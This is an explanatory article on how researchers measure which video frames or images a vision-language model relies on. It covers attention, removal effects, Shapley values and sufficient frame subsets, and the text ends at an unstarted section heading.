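# How vision-language models combine evidence from video frames and multiple images while they reason

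## How frames and images reach a model's answer

A vision-language model takes images or video together with text and generates text. People give such models a recording and ask what happened, or several photographs and ask what changed between them. Many current models write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. When the input contains several frames, the answer may depend on all, one, or none of them, since a model can sometimes infer the answer from the question's wording alone. Researchers use experiments to measure which frames or images support an answer and at what point they begin to do so. Understanding these experiments requires knowing how a frame is processed by the model.

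### From a clip to visual tokens

A model might be shown a short clip of a person with a jacket and asked whether the person is putting it on or taking it off. TVBench, a multiple-choice benchmark on the understanding of time in video, has questions of this kind, and *Map the Flow* (Kim, Kim and Han, 2025) used them to trace information through video models. In the jacket clip, a frame that shows one arm in a sleeve fits either answer. Only the order of the frames settles it, so this is joint evidence, which exists only in the combination of several frames. The colour of the jacket would be redundant evidence, because it is present in several frames and any one of them is enough.

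Their main model is LLaVA-NeXT-7B, an open model of about 7 billion parameters that they trained further on video. The system samples eight frames at equal intervals, so for a 40-second clip the model receives roughly one frame every five seconds and nothing in between. A vision encoder, a network pretrained on pictures, takes each frame at 336 by 336 pixels, divides it into a 24 by 24 grid of patches and turns each patch into a vector. A small projection network converts these vectors into the language model's format, and averaging over neighbouring patches shrinks the grid to 12 by 12. Each frame therefore becomes 144 visual tokens, the vectors that represent patches of an image or frame inside the language model, and eight frames become 1,152.

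The encoder processes each frame separately, so its visual tokens contain no information about other frames. Only the language model combines the frames. It receives one sequence containing the 144 tokens of frame 1, then those of frame 2, and so on to frame 8, followed by the tokens of the question. Mini-InternVL-4B, in the same study, uses 256 tokens per frame. A test on long videos used 24 frames of 144 tokens each, for a total of 3,456 visual tokens. Separate images can also enter one after another, though their order may carry no meaning.

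### Causal attention

The language model consists of layers, 32 in this case. In each layer, attention lets the vector at one position draw on the vectors at other positions:

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{qk^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right)v$$

Each position has a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*, all computed from its current vector. The query and key each have *d* entries, and their dot product gives a match score. The softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1, and the output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. Every layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel, each with its own weights.

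The mask *M* makes the attention causal. It adds zero to the score when the key comes from the same or an earlier position, and minus infinity when it comes from a later one, which gives the later position a weight of exactly zero. A patch in frame 5 can therefore draw on frames 1 to 5 but not on later frames, while a patch in frame 8 can draw on the whole clip. The question comes after the video, so its tokens can draw on every frame. The visual tokens cannot draw on the question, so the model encodes the jacket clip the same way whatever someone asks about it.

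A model can mix information from different frames through many attention connections. Among 1,152 visual tokens, the causal mask permits 664,128 connections per layer, counting each token's connection to itself, and 580,608 of these (87 percent) join tokens from two different frames. A single image has only the connections within one grid.

After the question, the model computes a probability for every possible next text token, picks one, appends it to the row and repeats. Each new token can draw on the frames, the question and all the text so far. A frame can therefore contribute to the answer directly, as when the answer token "off" draws on visual tokens. It can also make an indirect contribution through text the model has already generated, as when the trace describes a sleeve sliding down an arm and the answer draws on that description.

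### Three meanings of "when"

In this literature, "early" and "late" can refer to time in the video (from frame 1 to frame 8), depth in the network (from layer 1 to layer 32), or position in the reasoning trace, counted in steps. A step is one sentence or marked segment of the trace.

These scales run independently. The model passes the eight frames through all 32 layers before it writes its first word, and every word it writes then makes its own pass through the same 32 layers. The last sentence of a trace has early layers too, and the first frame of the clip can still influence it. So a report that "integration happens early" needs a scale. (Integration is the point, in layers or in reasoning steps, at which evidence from separate frames or images comes together.)

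The experiments measure different scales. The main analysis in Kim and colleagues' *Map the Flow* reads a multiple-choice answer from the last position of the input, with no reasoning trace, so its "early-to-middle" refers to layers. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) instead scores image regions for each step of long reasoning traces. It uses single images, so it measures position in the trace but not video time. A finding that frames combine in the middle layers is therefore compatible with a finding that a model returns to its images late in the trace.

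### Four families of attribution

An attribution score measures how much a part of the input contributed to a chosen output. The part may be a pixel, a visual token, an object or a frame, and the output may be one answer token, a reasoning step or the whole trace. Frame attribution gives each whole frame or image one score, so the jacket clip gets eight scores.

Attention weights are the scores that take the least extra computation, because the model already produces them. An experimenter can average them over heads and layers and sum them for each frame. A variant called attention rollout multiplies the weights through successive layers to follow information that passes through intermediate tokens.

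Gradient methods measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input value. Relevance propagation, a related method, distributes the output score backward through the network under rules that preserve the total. Both work backward through the network, which takes a lot of computation and memory for long traces. AttnLRP, a version of relevance propagation for attention layers, takes one backward pass for every token it explains. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that AttnLRP used 87 gigabytes of memory on sequences of around 3,000 tokens, while their own method used 31.

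Removal means hiding part of the input, or blocking access to it, and measuring how the output changes. For a region or frame *k* and the generated token *y* at position *t*, Kang and colleagues define the effect as a drop in log-probability:

$$\Delta_k(t) = \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid x \text{ without } k,\ y_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the input and *y* with the subscript *<t* is the text generated before position *t*. If "off" has probability 0.80 with all eight frames and 0.20 without frame 5, the effect of frame 5 is log(0.80/0.20), about 1.39. If removing a frame doesn't change the probability, its effect is zero. If the probability rises to 0.88 without frame 2, the effect of frame 2 is about −0.10, meaning that including it made "off" less likely. The effect on a whole reasoning step is the sum of the effects on its tokens.

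There are several ways to hide information from a model, and they are not equivalent. The definition above sets the attention scores toward the hidden tokens to minus infinity in all layers and heads, which keeps every other token in its place. Yuan and colleagues blur the pixels and encode the picture again. In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) substitute average values, arguing that zeros are arbitrary and may put the network in a state unlike anything in its training. Attention knockout is narrower and blocks only chosen connections in chosen layers.

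Under causal attention, later video frames can take in information from earlier ones. If an experimenter blocks only the text from attending to frame 5, the text may still get that frame's information through frames 6 to 8. Redundant frames are also hard to score. When two frames both show the jacket's colour, removing either one alone doesn't change the answer, so both score zero even though the answer depends on the pair. One way to divide the credit is to use Shapley values, which average a frame's effect over different combinations of the other frames.

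The remaining methods train an estimator to predict removal effects, which avoids repeating the removals for each new question. To build vStream, Kang and colleagues divided each image into regions, hid random combinations of them (32 per training example) and recorded the effects. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts these effects from attention weights, with one coefficient per attention head. Training used 2,000 examples and took about four and a half hours on one GPU. Once trained, the estimator adds almost no computation to generating the answer.

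The method in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does not fit neatly into any of these categories. It builds maps from the network's internal activations. In generated text, words already in the context leave traces in the activations that contaminate the map for later words. The method corrects for this problem, which is specific to generated text.

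### Teacher forcing

If an experimenter hides frame 5 and lets the model answer again, the model may write a different trace of a different length, so the two texts can't be compared token by token. Teacher forcing avoids this by scoring the model's original text on the altered input. At each position, the model receives the original text up to that point, and the experimenter records the probability of the original next token. The sum of the drops in log-probability over a reasoning step equals the log of the step's probability with the frame divided by its probability without it.

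The method measures support for the text the model wrote. It does not show what the model would have written without frame 5, which could be the same answer reached another way. Scoring only the final answer also tends to underestimate what the frames contribute indirectly, through the reasoning trace. For example, if the third sentence of the trace states that the jacket comes off, the answer can draw on that sentence, and hiding all eight frames may barely lower the answer's probability even though the frames contributed through the text. Scoring the complete response, as Yuan and colleagues do in their main evaluation, also captures the third sentence's loss of support.

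### Testing whether the scores are faithful

Nobody has a list of the frames a model relied on, so researchers test attribution scores by removing the scored parts of the input and measuring how the model's output changes. Faithfulness is how well the scores predict those changes.

In the deletion test, the experimenter removes parts of the input one at a time, from highest-scoring to lowest, and plots the probability of the original text after each removal. Good scores make the curve fall quickly, so a smaller area under it is better. The insertion test starts with every part hidden and restores them in the same order, so good scores make the curve rise quickly and a larger area is better. With eight frames as the parts, each test takes nine forward passes.

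Yuan and colleagues split the tokens of a single image into up to 20 groups, blur or restore them one group at a time, and keep the reasoning trace fixed by teacher forcing. They plot the geometric mean of the token probabilities, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 questions designed to be unanswerable from text alone, attention rollout reached an insertion area of 0.539 and a deletion area of 0.439 with Qwen3-VL-8B, while their own method reached 0.600 and 0.352. The deletion curve stays flat when removing a patch makes the original text more probable, so a misleading frame would not show up on it, whereas the log-probability formula gives such a frame a negative score. Yuan and colleagues list multi-image reasoning among the settings still to test.

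Another test compares rankings. The experimenter measures the removal effect of each part, ranks the parts by it, ranks them again by attribution score, and computes Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *n* is the number of parts and *d* is the difference between a part's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1. For eight frames, exchanging two neighbours in the ranking still leaves 0.98. A method that places the one decisive frame last and gets the order of the other seven right scores 0.33, which looks like weak success and would be a serious failure for the jacket question. For this reason it helps to report a second figure, the drop in log-probability after removal of the top-scoring parts.

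Kang and colleagues report both. These are their averages for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking over five kinds of task, all on single images:

| Method | Rank correlation with actual removal effects | Log-probability drop, top 5 regions removed | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Average attention weights | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| Input gradients | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
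| Relevance propagation (AttnLRP) | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| Token Activation Map | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.90 |
| vStream | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

The top row is odd because random scores should have a rank correlation near zero, so the column is more reliable for comparing methods than as an absolute measure. vStream also has some advantage because it learned to predict the same kind of masking that the test applies. Its training data also matter: an estimator trained only on mathematics problems reached 0.54 on documents, compared with 0.70 for one trained on documents.

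### The dispute over attention weights

Average attention barely beats random scores on rank correlation in that table. The debate over what attention weights explain predates vision-language models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) examined recurrent text networks, an earlier design that processes a sentence word by word. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of importance, and different attention should produce a different prediction. Neither held consistently. On film reviews, attention's correlation with gradients averaged 0.37 on Kendall's scale, where 1 is full agreement, and its correlation with the effect of leaving a word out was about 0.30. One network gave a scathing review a score of 0.01, with heavy attention on the word "waste". When they substituted weights that fell mainly on "was", the score stayed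 at 0.01.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights. They argued that a network learns its attention together with everything else, so weights inserted by hand belong to no trained model, and that the learned weights can be an explanation even if others exist. They also found that the learned weights held information about which words matter, by giving them to a simpler network that treats each word in isolation. On a task of detecting diabetes from hospital notes, this network scored 0.753 with the learned weights, 0.404 with uniform weights and 0.503 with adversarial weights, which were trained to differ from the original ones while keeping the predictions. On a similar task about anaemia, however, the adversarial weights did just as well as the learned ones.

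A visual token can receive high attention and still contribute little to a vision-language model's answer. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found visual tokens that attract high attention whatever word the model is processing. Most of these "visual sink tokens" lie in the background. Blocking the text from attending to them hardly changed performance, while blocking the same number of random visual tokens caused a significant drop. This happens because a token contributes its attention weight times its value vector, so a large weight on a small vector adds little. *VisiPruner* (2025) reports such small value vectors for sink tokens. In one example it gives, removing the sink tokens freed an attention weight of 0.053, and about 95 percent of that moved to similar tokens in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the input) rather than to other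 parts of the picture.

Kim and colleagues found a similar gap in whole attention heads when they tested ten open models on naming the main object in a photograph. Heads that gave more attention to the image did not necessarily contribute more. The effect was also spread across many heads. In 80 percent of cases with LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5 percent of it, so switching off heads one at a time missed most of their combined effect.

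*Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (2025) concludes that attention shows "where signals are routed, not whether they were decisive", and *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs* (2026) also warns that attention can shift without much change in the output. That seems right for raw weights. Attention still holds information about removal effects, but a plain average loses much of it. vStream computes its scores from the same attention weights and raises the rank correlation from 0.40 to 0.72 by learning which heads to count. The evidence from vision-language models here comes from single images. In video, a frame that happens to contain several sink tokens would look important in a per-frame total of attention.

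### Open and closed models

Reading attention weights, computing gradients and blocking connections inside a layer all require access to the model's internals. Teacher forcing requires at least the probabilities the model assigns to a text the experimenter supplies. Researchers therefore run most of these experiments on open models, mostly small ones. The four models in the vStream study have 7 to 9 billion parameters. Yuan and colleagues used models with 4 and 8 billion, and the video models in Kim and colleagues' *Map the Flow* have 4 to 13 billion. These experiments cannot show whether the largest commercial systems combine frames in the same layers or at the same points in their reasoning.

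Some methods need less access to the model. ReAGent uses no gradients; it replaces input tokens and observes how the predicted probabilities change. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025) describes its method, EAGLE, as black-box. EAGLE searches for a small set of image regions that is both sufficient and necessary for a chosen part of the output. The EAGLE experiments also used open models.

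With a fully closed model, a tester can only change the input, by removing, blurring or replacing a frame, and compare the answers. This measure is coarse because a frame may weaken or strengthen an answer without changing its wording. The tester also has to repeat each run to separate the frame's effect from chance variation. Such a test can show that the answer to the jacket question depends on frame 5, but not in which layer the model combined information from frames 5 and 6. Nor can the tester keep the reasoning trace fixed while removing the frame.

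## Sharing credit among frames with Shapley values

Removing one frame at a time gives redundant frames a score of zero, and Shapley values are one way to avoid this. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide the reward of a cooperative game among its players. *Play Fair* (Price and Damen, 2020) was the first paper to treat the frames of a video as the players.

### The definition

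Let *N* be the set of *n* frames in a clip, and let *v*(*S*) be the model's score for a chosen answer when it receives only the frames in the set *S*. The Shapley value of frame *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the amount frame *i* adds to the score when the frames in *S* are already there. To see where the fraction comes from, suppose the frames arrive one at a time in random order. The fraction is the probability that the frames in *S*, and no others, arrive before frame *i*. The Shapley value is therefore the average gain in score at the moment frame *i* arrives, taken over all possible orders. (The order of arrival is only a device for the calculation. The model always receives the frames in their original sequence.)

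Price and Damen list three axioms that a fair division should satisfy. Efficiency requires the frames' values to add up to the score with all frames minus the score with none. Symmetry requires equal values for two frames that add the same amount to every set. Monotonicity requires a frame's value for "off" to be at least as high as its value for "on" if the frame adds at least as much to the score of "off" in every set. Only the Shapley value satisfies all three. Other presentations replace monotonicity with two simpler conditions: a frame that never changes the score gets zero, and the values for a sum of two scores are the sums of the separate values. The second condition helps in studying mistakes, because subtracting a frame's value for the wrong answer from its value for the right one shows which answer the frame favoured.

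The models in *Play Fair* are classifiers that choose one of 174 fixed action labels and generate no text. The dataset, Something-Something v2, consists of short clips of people handling objects, with labels such as "pulling something from behind something". In one clip of a cupboard closing, the first frame, with the door open, and the frame where the door had just shut had the two highest Shapley values. Two gradient-based methods highlighted only the first frame. Price and Damen also found that some frames had negative values, meaning that they lowered the score of the correct action.

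Exact values soon become impractical to compute as the number of frames grows. Eight frames have 256 subsets, which is manageable, but 180 frames have about 10^54. Price and Damen therefore sample subsets, building them up one frame at a time, so that computation increases in proportion to the number of frames. The other studies here that use Shapley values also rely on samples, so small differences between frames may reflect sampling error.

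### Redundant and joint evidence in a three-frame clip

Take a clip with three frames in which the score is 1 if the model gets the answer and 0 otherwise. In the first case, frame 1 or frame 2 alone is enough, as when both show the jacket's colour. In the second case the model needs both, as when the question is about the direction of a movement. Frame 3 is irrelevant in both. In every order of arrival, one frame brings the score from 0 to 1 and gets all the credit for that order:

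| Order of arrival | Frame credited when 1 or 2 is enough | Frame credited when both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 1 |

If either frame 1 or frame 2 is enough, whichever of them is added first gets the credit, and if both are needed, whichever is added second gets it. In both cases, each of these frames gets the credit in three of the six orders, so the Shapley values are 1/2 for frame 1, 1/2 for frame 2 and 0 for frame 3.

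Removing one frame at a time from the full clip gives different scores in the two cases. With redundant evidence, no single removal changes the answer, so the scores are 0, 0 and 0. With joint evidence, removing either frame 1 or frame 2 loses the answer, so the scores are 1, 1 and 0. This method therefore gives redundant evidence no credit and counts joint evidence twice, since the scores add up to 2 when the total should be 1. Shapley values add up to 1 in both cases, but they are the same in both, so they don't show whether the evidence is redundant or joint.

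The pairwise interaction does tell them apart. It is the effect of adding frame 1 when frame 2 is present, minus the effect of adding frame 1 when frame 2 is absent:

$$I_{12} = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\}) - v(\{1\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

This is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for redundant evidence and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for joint evidence. Adding frame 3 to every set leaves both results unchanged. In a longer clip, the experimenter would average the interaction over different sets of the remaining frames, as with the Shapley value.

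Real scores are harder to interpret because two frames may share one piece of information and jointly supply another, and the two effects can cancel. If half the score depends on the jacket's colour, which either frame shows, and half on the direction of movement, which requires both, the interaction is −1/2 + 1/2 = 0, the same as for two unrelated frames. The unit of the score also matters. Suppose either of two independent frames alone raises the probability of an answer from 0.50 to 0.80, and both together raise it to 0.94. Each frame multiplies the odds by four, so the interaction in log-odds is zero, but in probability it is 0.94 − 0.80 − 0.80 + 0.50 = −0.16. The frames look redundant only because probability can't rise above 1. The amount of computation is also a problem, since 180 frames form 16,110 pairs.

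### Blank, delete or repeat

To compute *v*(*S*), the experimenter has to decide what the model receives in place of the missing frames. Price and Damen delete them and shorten the clip. They argue that any substitute picture strongly influences the scores, and that duplicated frames can make a classifier respond uncharacteristically. But many classifiers accept only a fixed number of frames, so Price and Damen train a separate small network for each clip length from one frame to eight and average their outputs. As Wijayasingha (2026) points out in *Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding*, the resulting scores explain this combined model, not the original fixed-length classifier.

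Wijayasingha fills each gap with a copy of the nearest earlier frame that remains, or the nearest later one if there is none. The paper compares this with four alternatives by measuring how far each shifts the classifier's output probabilities away from those for the original clip. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. These are the values multiplied by 10,000:

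| Replacement for a missing frame | UCF101 (classifier MC3-18) | Something-Something v2 (classifier V-JEPA 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of nearest earlier frame | 3.6 | 107.6 |
| Copy of nearest later frame | 3.7 | 116.3 |
| Blend of neighbouring frames | 4.2 | 143.6 |
| Average of the available frames | 10.9 | 187.4 |
| Black frame | 10.6 | 189.7 |

UCF101 is a collection of clips of human actions such as archery, many of which are recognisable from a single frame. On UCF101, replacing a frame with a black one changes the output about three times as much as replacing it with a copy of a neighbouring frame. On Something-Something v2, it changes the output about 1.8 times as much.

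Removing a frame should disturb the model as little as possible, so that the frame's score reflects only the loss of its evidence. Suppose "off" has probability 0.80 with all eight frames, 0.20 when frame 5 is black, and 0.50 when a copy of frame 4 replaces it. The log-probability drops by 1.39 with the black frame and by 0.47 with the copy. If the copy causes no disturbance, two-thirds of the first drop is a reaction to the black picture. But copies can also cause trouble. They freeze a movement and then make it jump, which could mislead a model that has to count repetitions or judge speed. Deletion keeps only real frames but moves the later ones to earlier positions. Wijayasingha's comparison doesn't include deletion, so it doesn't settle the disagreement with Price and Damen over duplicated frames.

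All of these measurements come from classifiers. Many vision-language models accept a varying number of frames, so an experimenter could delete frames without training anything extra.

### How much credit video gets next to text

Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, extend the method to models that answer questions about video. They treat every frame, and every word, number or punctuation mark in the question and answer options, as a player in one game. The score is the model's logit (its raw output before conversion to a probability) for the letter of the correct option. To leave a player out, they black out the frame or replace the word with blank space.

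The experiments covered six models on four multiple-choice benchmarks, with 50 questions from EgoSchema and 60 each from HD-EPIC, MVBench and LVBench. EgoSchema and HD-EPIC use first-person video. Average clip length ranges from 16 seconds on MVBench to more than an hour on LVBench. Two of the models, FrozenBiLM and InternVideo, are older designs that score each answer option separately. The other four (VideoLLaMA2, LLaVA-Video, LongVA and VideoLLaMA3) generate text with a large language model. The experiments took about 7,200 GPU hours.

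Pollard and Wray summarise the Shapley values in two ways. Modality Contribution adds up the absolute values of all frames and divides by the total for all frames and words. Per-Feature Contribution averages the absolute values separately for frames, question words and answer words, then rescales the three averages to add up to 1, so equal shares would be one-third each.

On EgoSchema, video received 15 percent of the total credit in LLaVA-Video, the question 15 percent and the answer options 70 percent. In LongVA, video received 12 percent and the options 75 percent. Of the four newer models, VideoLLaMA3 had the highest video share, 30 percent, with 14 percent for the question and 56 percent for the options. Per feature, video's share in the models with many frames was 16 percent for LLaVA-Video, 7 percent for LongVA and 14 percent for VideoLLaMA3. Pollard and Wray conclude that these models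 under-use video.

One possible objection is that the text simply has more players. EgoSchema questions average 24 words and the answer options about 109, or 133 words in all, while VideoLLaMA2 receives only 16 frames. If every frame and word had the same absolute value, video would get 16/(16 + 133), or 11 percent. Applying this calculation to all six models separates two groups:

| Model | Frames | EgoSchema: video share if all players were equal | EgoSchema: measured | HD-EPIC: video share if all players were equal | HD-EPIC: measured |
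|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenBiLM | 10 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| InternVideo | 10 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 16 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| LLaVA-Video | 64 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| LongVA | 128 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 180 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.36 |

For the models with 10 or 16 frames, having fewer frames than words is enough to explain video's low share of the credit. VideoLLaMA2 matches the equal-credit figure on both benchmarks, and InternVideo gives frames more than equal credit would. The frame and word counts can't explain video's low share for the three models with 64 frames or more. LongVA has about as many frames as words on EgoSchema, but video gets only an eighth of the credit. The word counts may leave out punctuation, but VideoLLaMA3 would need about 420 text players, more than three times the word count, for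 equal credit to give video its 30 percent share.

The per-feature figures have the opposite weakness, because the average value of a frame falls as the sampling gets denser, even if the model uses the video just as much. Under the symmetry axiom, interchangeable frames split their credit equally. If the jacket's colour is visible throughout a clip, each of 16 frames gets 1/16 of the credit for it, and each of 180 frames gets 1/180. EgoSchema clips last three minutes, so VideoLLaMA3 receives one frame per second, and many of those frames must be nearly identical. The share of total credit doesn't have this problem and is the better evidence that the long-context models favour text.

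Sampling error is harder to rule out. Pollard and Wray estimated each set of values from 5,000 subsets, which for 180 frames and 133 words would cover only about 16 complete orders of arrival. They checked that 5,000 subsets were enough on FrozenBiLM, which takes 10 frames. Random errors also inflate a sum of absolute values, because positive and negative errors don't cancel, so VideoLLaMA3's 30 percent may be too high. In one of the VideoLLaMA3 examples, frames with almost the same content received very different values, which could reflect sampling error or real sensitivity to a frame's position.

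Masking the whole video, the whole question or all the options at once avoids the sampling problem. VideoLLaMA3 answered 70 percent of the EgoSchema questions correctly with the full input, 44 percent with all frames black, 64 percent without the question and 22 percent without the options. Random guessing gives 20 percent. So the model uses the video, but it still got more than half as many questions right without it, even though EgoSchema's questions were meant to require the whole clip. LLaVA-Video scored 76 percent without the question and 72 percent with the full input, a difference of only two of the 50 questions.

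The large credit for answer options is weaker evidence of reliance on text than the 44 percent with black frames. Without the options, the model has to choose a letter that no longer stands for anything. Answering in this format takes both the video and the options, so the options would get a lot of credit even with a model that used the video perfectly.

Pollard and Wray then made the questions harder by adding wrong options taken from other questions. With 5 to 20 extra options, the per-feature share of video rose and the share of the answer words fell. Part of this is probably dilution again, since more options mean more answer words to divide the credit among. The drop in accuracy when the video is blacked out is a safer measure of how much the model depends on it. With ten extra options on EgoSchema, blacking out the video lowered VideoLLaMA3's accuracy by 40 points, compared with 26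 originally. On LVBench the drop shrank from 20 points to 15, so extra options did not make the model depend more on the video there.

When only the frames with positive Shapley values were blacked out, LLaVA-Video lost 26 points on EgoSchema, as many as it lost without any video. VideoLLaMA3 lost only 6 points, although it also lost 26 without any video. Its frames with negative values evidently still contained most of what it needed, as one would expect when 180 frames overlap heavily. In a separate comparison, Gemini, a commercial model, ranked the frames by importance, and in most cases its rankings had almost no correlation with the Shapley values. This could be because Gemini's rankings don't measure what the other models used, and because near-identical frames have no meaningful order. But these reasons make it hard to explain one example, where the question was about a jack of spades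 and a frame that showed the card received a value close to zero.

All of these scores are computed with black frames in place of missing ones. On average, a random subset leaves half the frames black, which is unlike ordinary video. Pollard and Wray report no comparison with deleted or copied frames, so it is unknown how much using black frames affects the 12 to 30 percent.

### Sets of frames that are each enough

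Wijayasingha drops the attempt to give each frame a number and searches for sufficient frame subsets instead. A set of frames *S* is sufficient if the classifier, given only those frames (with copies filling the gaps), keeps nearly all of its original probability for the predicted class:

$$\frac{p(\text{all frames}) - p(S)}{p(\text{all frames})} \le \tau$$

Wijayasingha sets τ to 0.1 for most of the experiments, so a prediction with probability 0.80 has to stay at 0.72 or higher.

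The search starts with the full clip and repeatedly removes the frame whose loss leaves the probability highest. Once every frame is gone, it puts them back in reverse order until the set is sufficient. It then sets those frames aside and repeats the procedure on the rest, stopping when the remaining frames can no longer support the prediction. On the three-frame clip, the search finds two sufficient subsets of one frame each if either frame 1 or frame 2 is enough, and one subset of two frames if both are needed, a distinction that Shapley values don't show.

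The experiments cover four classifiers and no vision-language model. On UCF101, the MC3-18 classifier needed an average of 1.1 frames to reach 84 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent using all 16 frames. On Something-Something v2, the TimeSformer classifier needed an average of 2.8 of its 8 frames to maintain its 48 percent accuracy. For "bending something until it breaks", two frames were enough, one showing an intact match and one showing a broken match.

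The subsets can also explain errors. V-JEPA 2 labelled one clip "stuffing something into something" when the person only pretended to, then took the object back out. The subsets supporting the wrong label came mainly from the early part of the clip. When Wijayasingha kept only a subset that supported the correct label, including a frame where the person takes the object back, the probability of that label rose from 0.09 to 0.91.

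Sampled Shapley values ranked frames poorly in this study. In an insertion test on V-JEPA 2, they gave an area of 0.573, compared with 0.572 for a random order and 0.783 for the subset search. The other three classifiers showed the same pattern. Part of the search's advantage comes from choosing its order by the same probability that the test measures. Overlapping frames are probably another cause of the gap, because when many frames share the credit, the top few in a Shapley ranking may all show the same thing. Values that divide credit correctly can therefore be a poor guide to which frames to keep.

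Wijayasingha suggests that classifiers that can rely on more sufficient subsets of frames tend to perform better. V-JEPA 2 had 3.6 such subsets per clip and 67 percent accuracy, while TimeSformer had 1.9 and 48 percent. But V-JEPA 2 received 16 frames and TimeSformer 8, so V-JEPA 2 had more room for separate subsets. Several subsets may also consist of near-copies of the same moment, and the method cannot detect this. The method needs 135 model evaluations for a 16-frame clip.

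### Separating where from when

A frame can matter because of what it shows or because of how it differs from the frames around it. *Disentangling Where and When* (Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli, 2026) separates the two by fitting two masks to each clip. One mask selects regions of the picture and blurs the rest. The other selects frames and replaces each discarded frame with a copy of the nearest kept one, which stops the movement but leaves the scene visible. The main experiments also use classifiers, which take eight frames per clip and output a verb and a noun, such as "wash" and "knife". The noun's probability guides the choice of regions, and the verb's guides the choice of frames.

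On the kitchen videos of EPIC-Kitchens-55, one classifier, TSM, needed about a quarter of the frames. Keeping only those preserved its prediction in 98 percent of clips, and removing them changed it in 62 percent. On EGTEA Gaze+, a smaller collection of first-person videos, TSM needed even fewer frames for some verbs. In clips it labelled "wash", the mask kept an average of 0.8 of the 8 frames, and TSM was still about 90 percent confident. For "cut", the mask kept an average of 1.4 frames, and TSM was 85 percent confident.

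An average below one frame means that the movement contributed almost nothing. The classifier still received images from the clip, because copies of its frames fill the discarded positions. Based on five clips, Vasu and colleagues hypothesise that the classifier recognises washing from the sink and the running water. They propose testing this directly by filling the whole clip with one frame and checking whether the classifier's confidence stays high.

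The masks did much worse on Something-Something v2, where the labels depend more on movement. For TSM, they kept 22 percent of the frames and preserved the prediction in only 13 percent of clips. For TimeSformer, they kept 26 percent of the frames and preserved the prediction in 41 percent of clips. Wijayasingha's search found small sufficient subsets for a TimeSformer classifier on the same dataset, so such subsets probably exist and the fitted masks often miss them. The dataset's labels don't split into a verb and a noun, so Vasu and colleagues had to guide the frame mask with the amount of visible motion instead.

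An explanation that selects more of the video can look better on an insertion test without being more precise. In their study, they built artificial masks in which 90 percent of the selected positions were important, and enlarged them from 5 to 60 percent of the clip. The insertion area rose by 61 percent, while the deletion area fell by 10 percent.

### Showing the model half a clip

A coarser experiment on a vision-language model treats each half of the clip as a unit. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 multiple-choice questions from NExT-QA, a benchmark with questions about causes, the order of events and simple descriptions. The model received up to 18 frames from the whole clip, 6 frames spread evenly over it, 6 from the first half, or 6 from the second half. Google's interface returns the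 probabilities of the most likely next tokens. Ortiz used these to compute the probability of each of the five answer letters and took the highest as the model's confidence.

| Frames supplied | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 18, whole clip | 82.4% | 0.871 |
| 6, whole clip | 81.3% | 0.876 |
| 6, first half only | 77.3% | 0.861 |
| 6, second half only | 78.7% | 0.872 |

Ortiz concludes that the model doesn't detect when half the evidence is missing. The fair baseline is 6 frames from the whole clip, because each half also supplied 6. Against this baseline, accuracy fell by 4.0 points with the first half and 2.6 with the second, while confidence fell by 0.015 and 0.004. Confidence was 6 points above accuracy with the whole clip and about 9 points above it with either half.

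So confidence hardly changed, but there was little reason for it to change, because the two halves of the clip are largely redundant for these questions. With accuracy as the score, the interaction between the halves is 81.3 − 77.3 − 78.7 plus the accuracy without any video, which Ortiz did not measure. The interaction is negative, which indicates redundancy, if that accuracy is below 74.7 percent, and random guessing gives 20 percent. In a second version of the experiment, in which the model stated its confidence as a number, accuracy was no lower with the halves (74.3 and 74.7 percent) than with 6 frames from the whole clip (72.6 percent).

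A minority of the 300 questions may have answers that appear only in the missing half. High confidence on those questions would be a clear failure, but it might not show in the average, and Ortiz doesn't report them separately. One could find them by having people mark where in each clip the answer appears, then compare the model's confidence with and without that half.

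## Blocking attention between frames to find where evidence is combined

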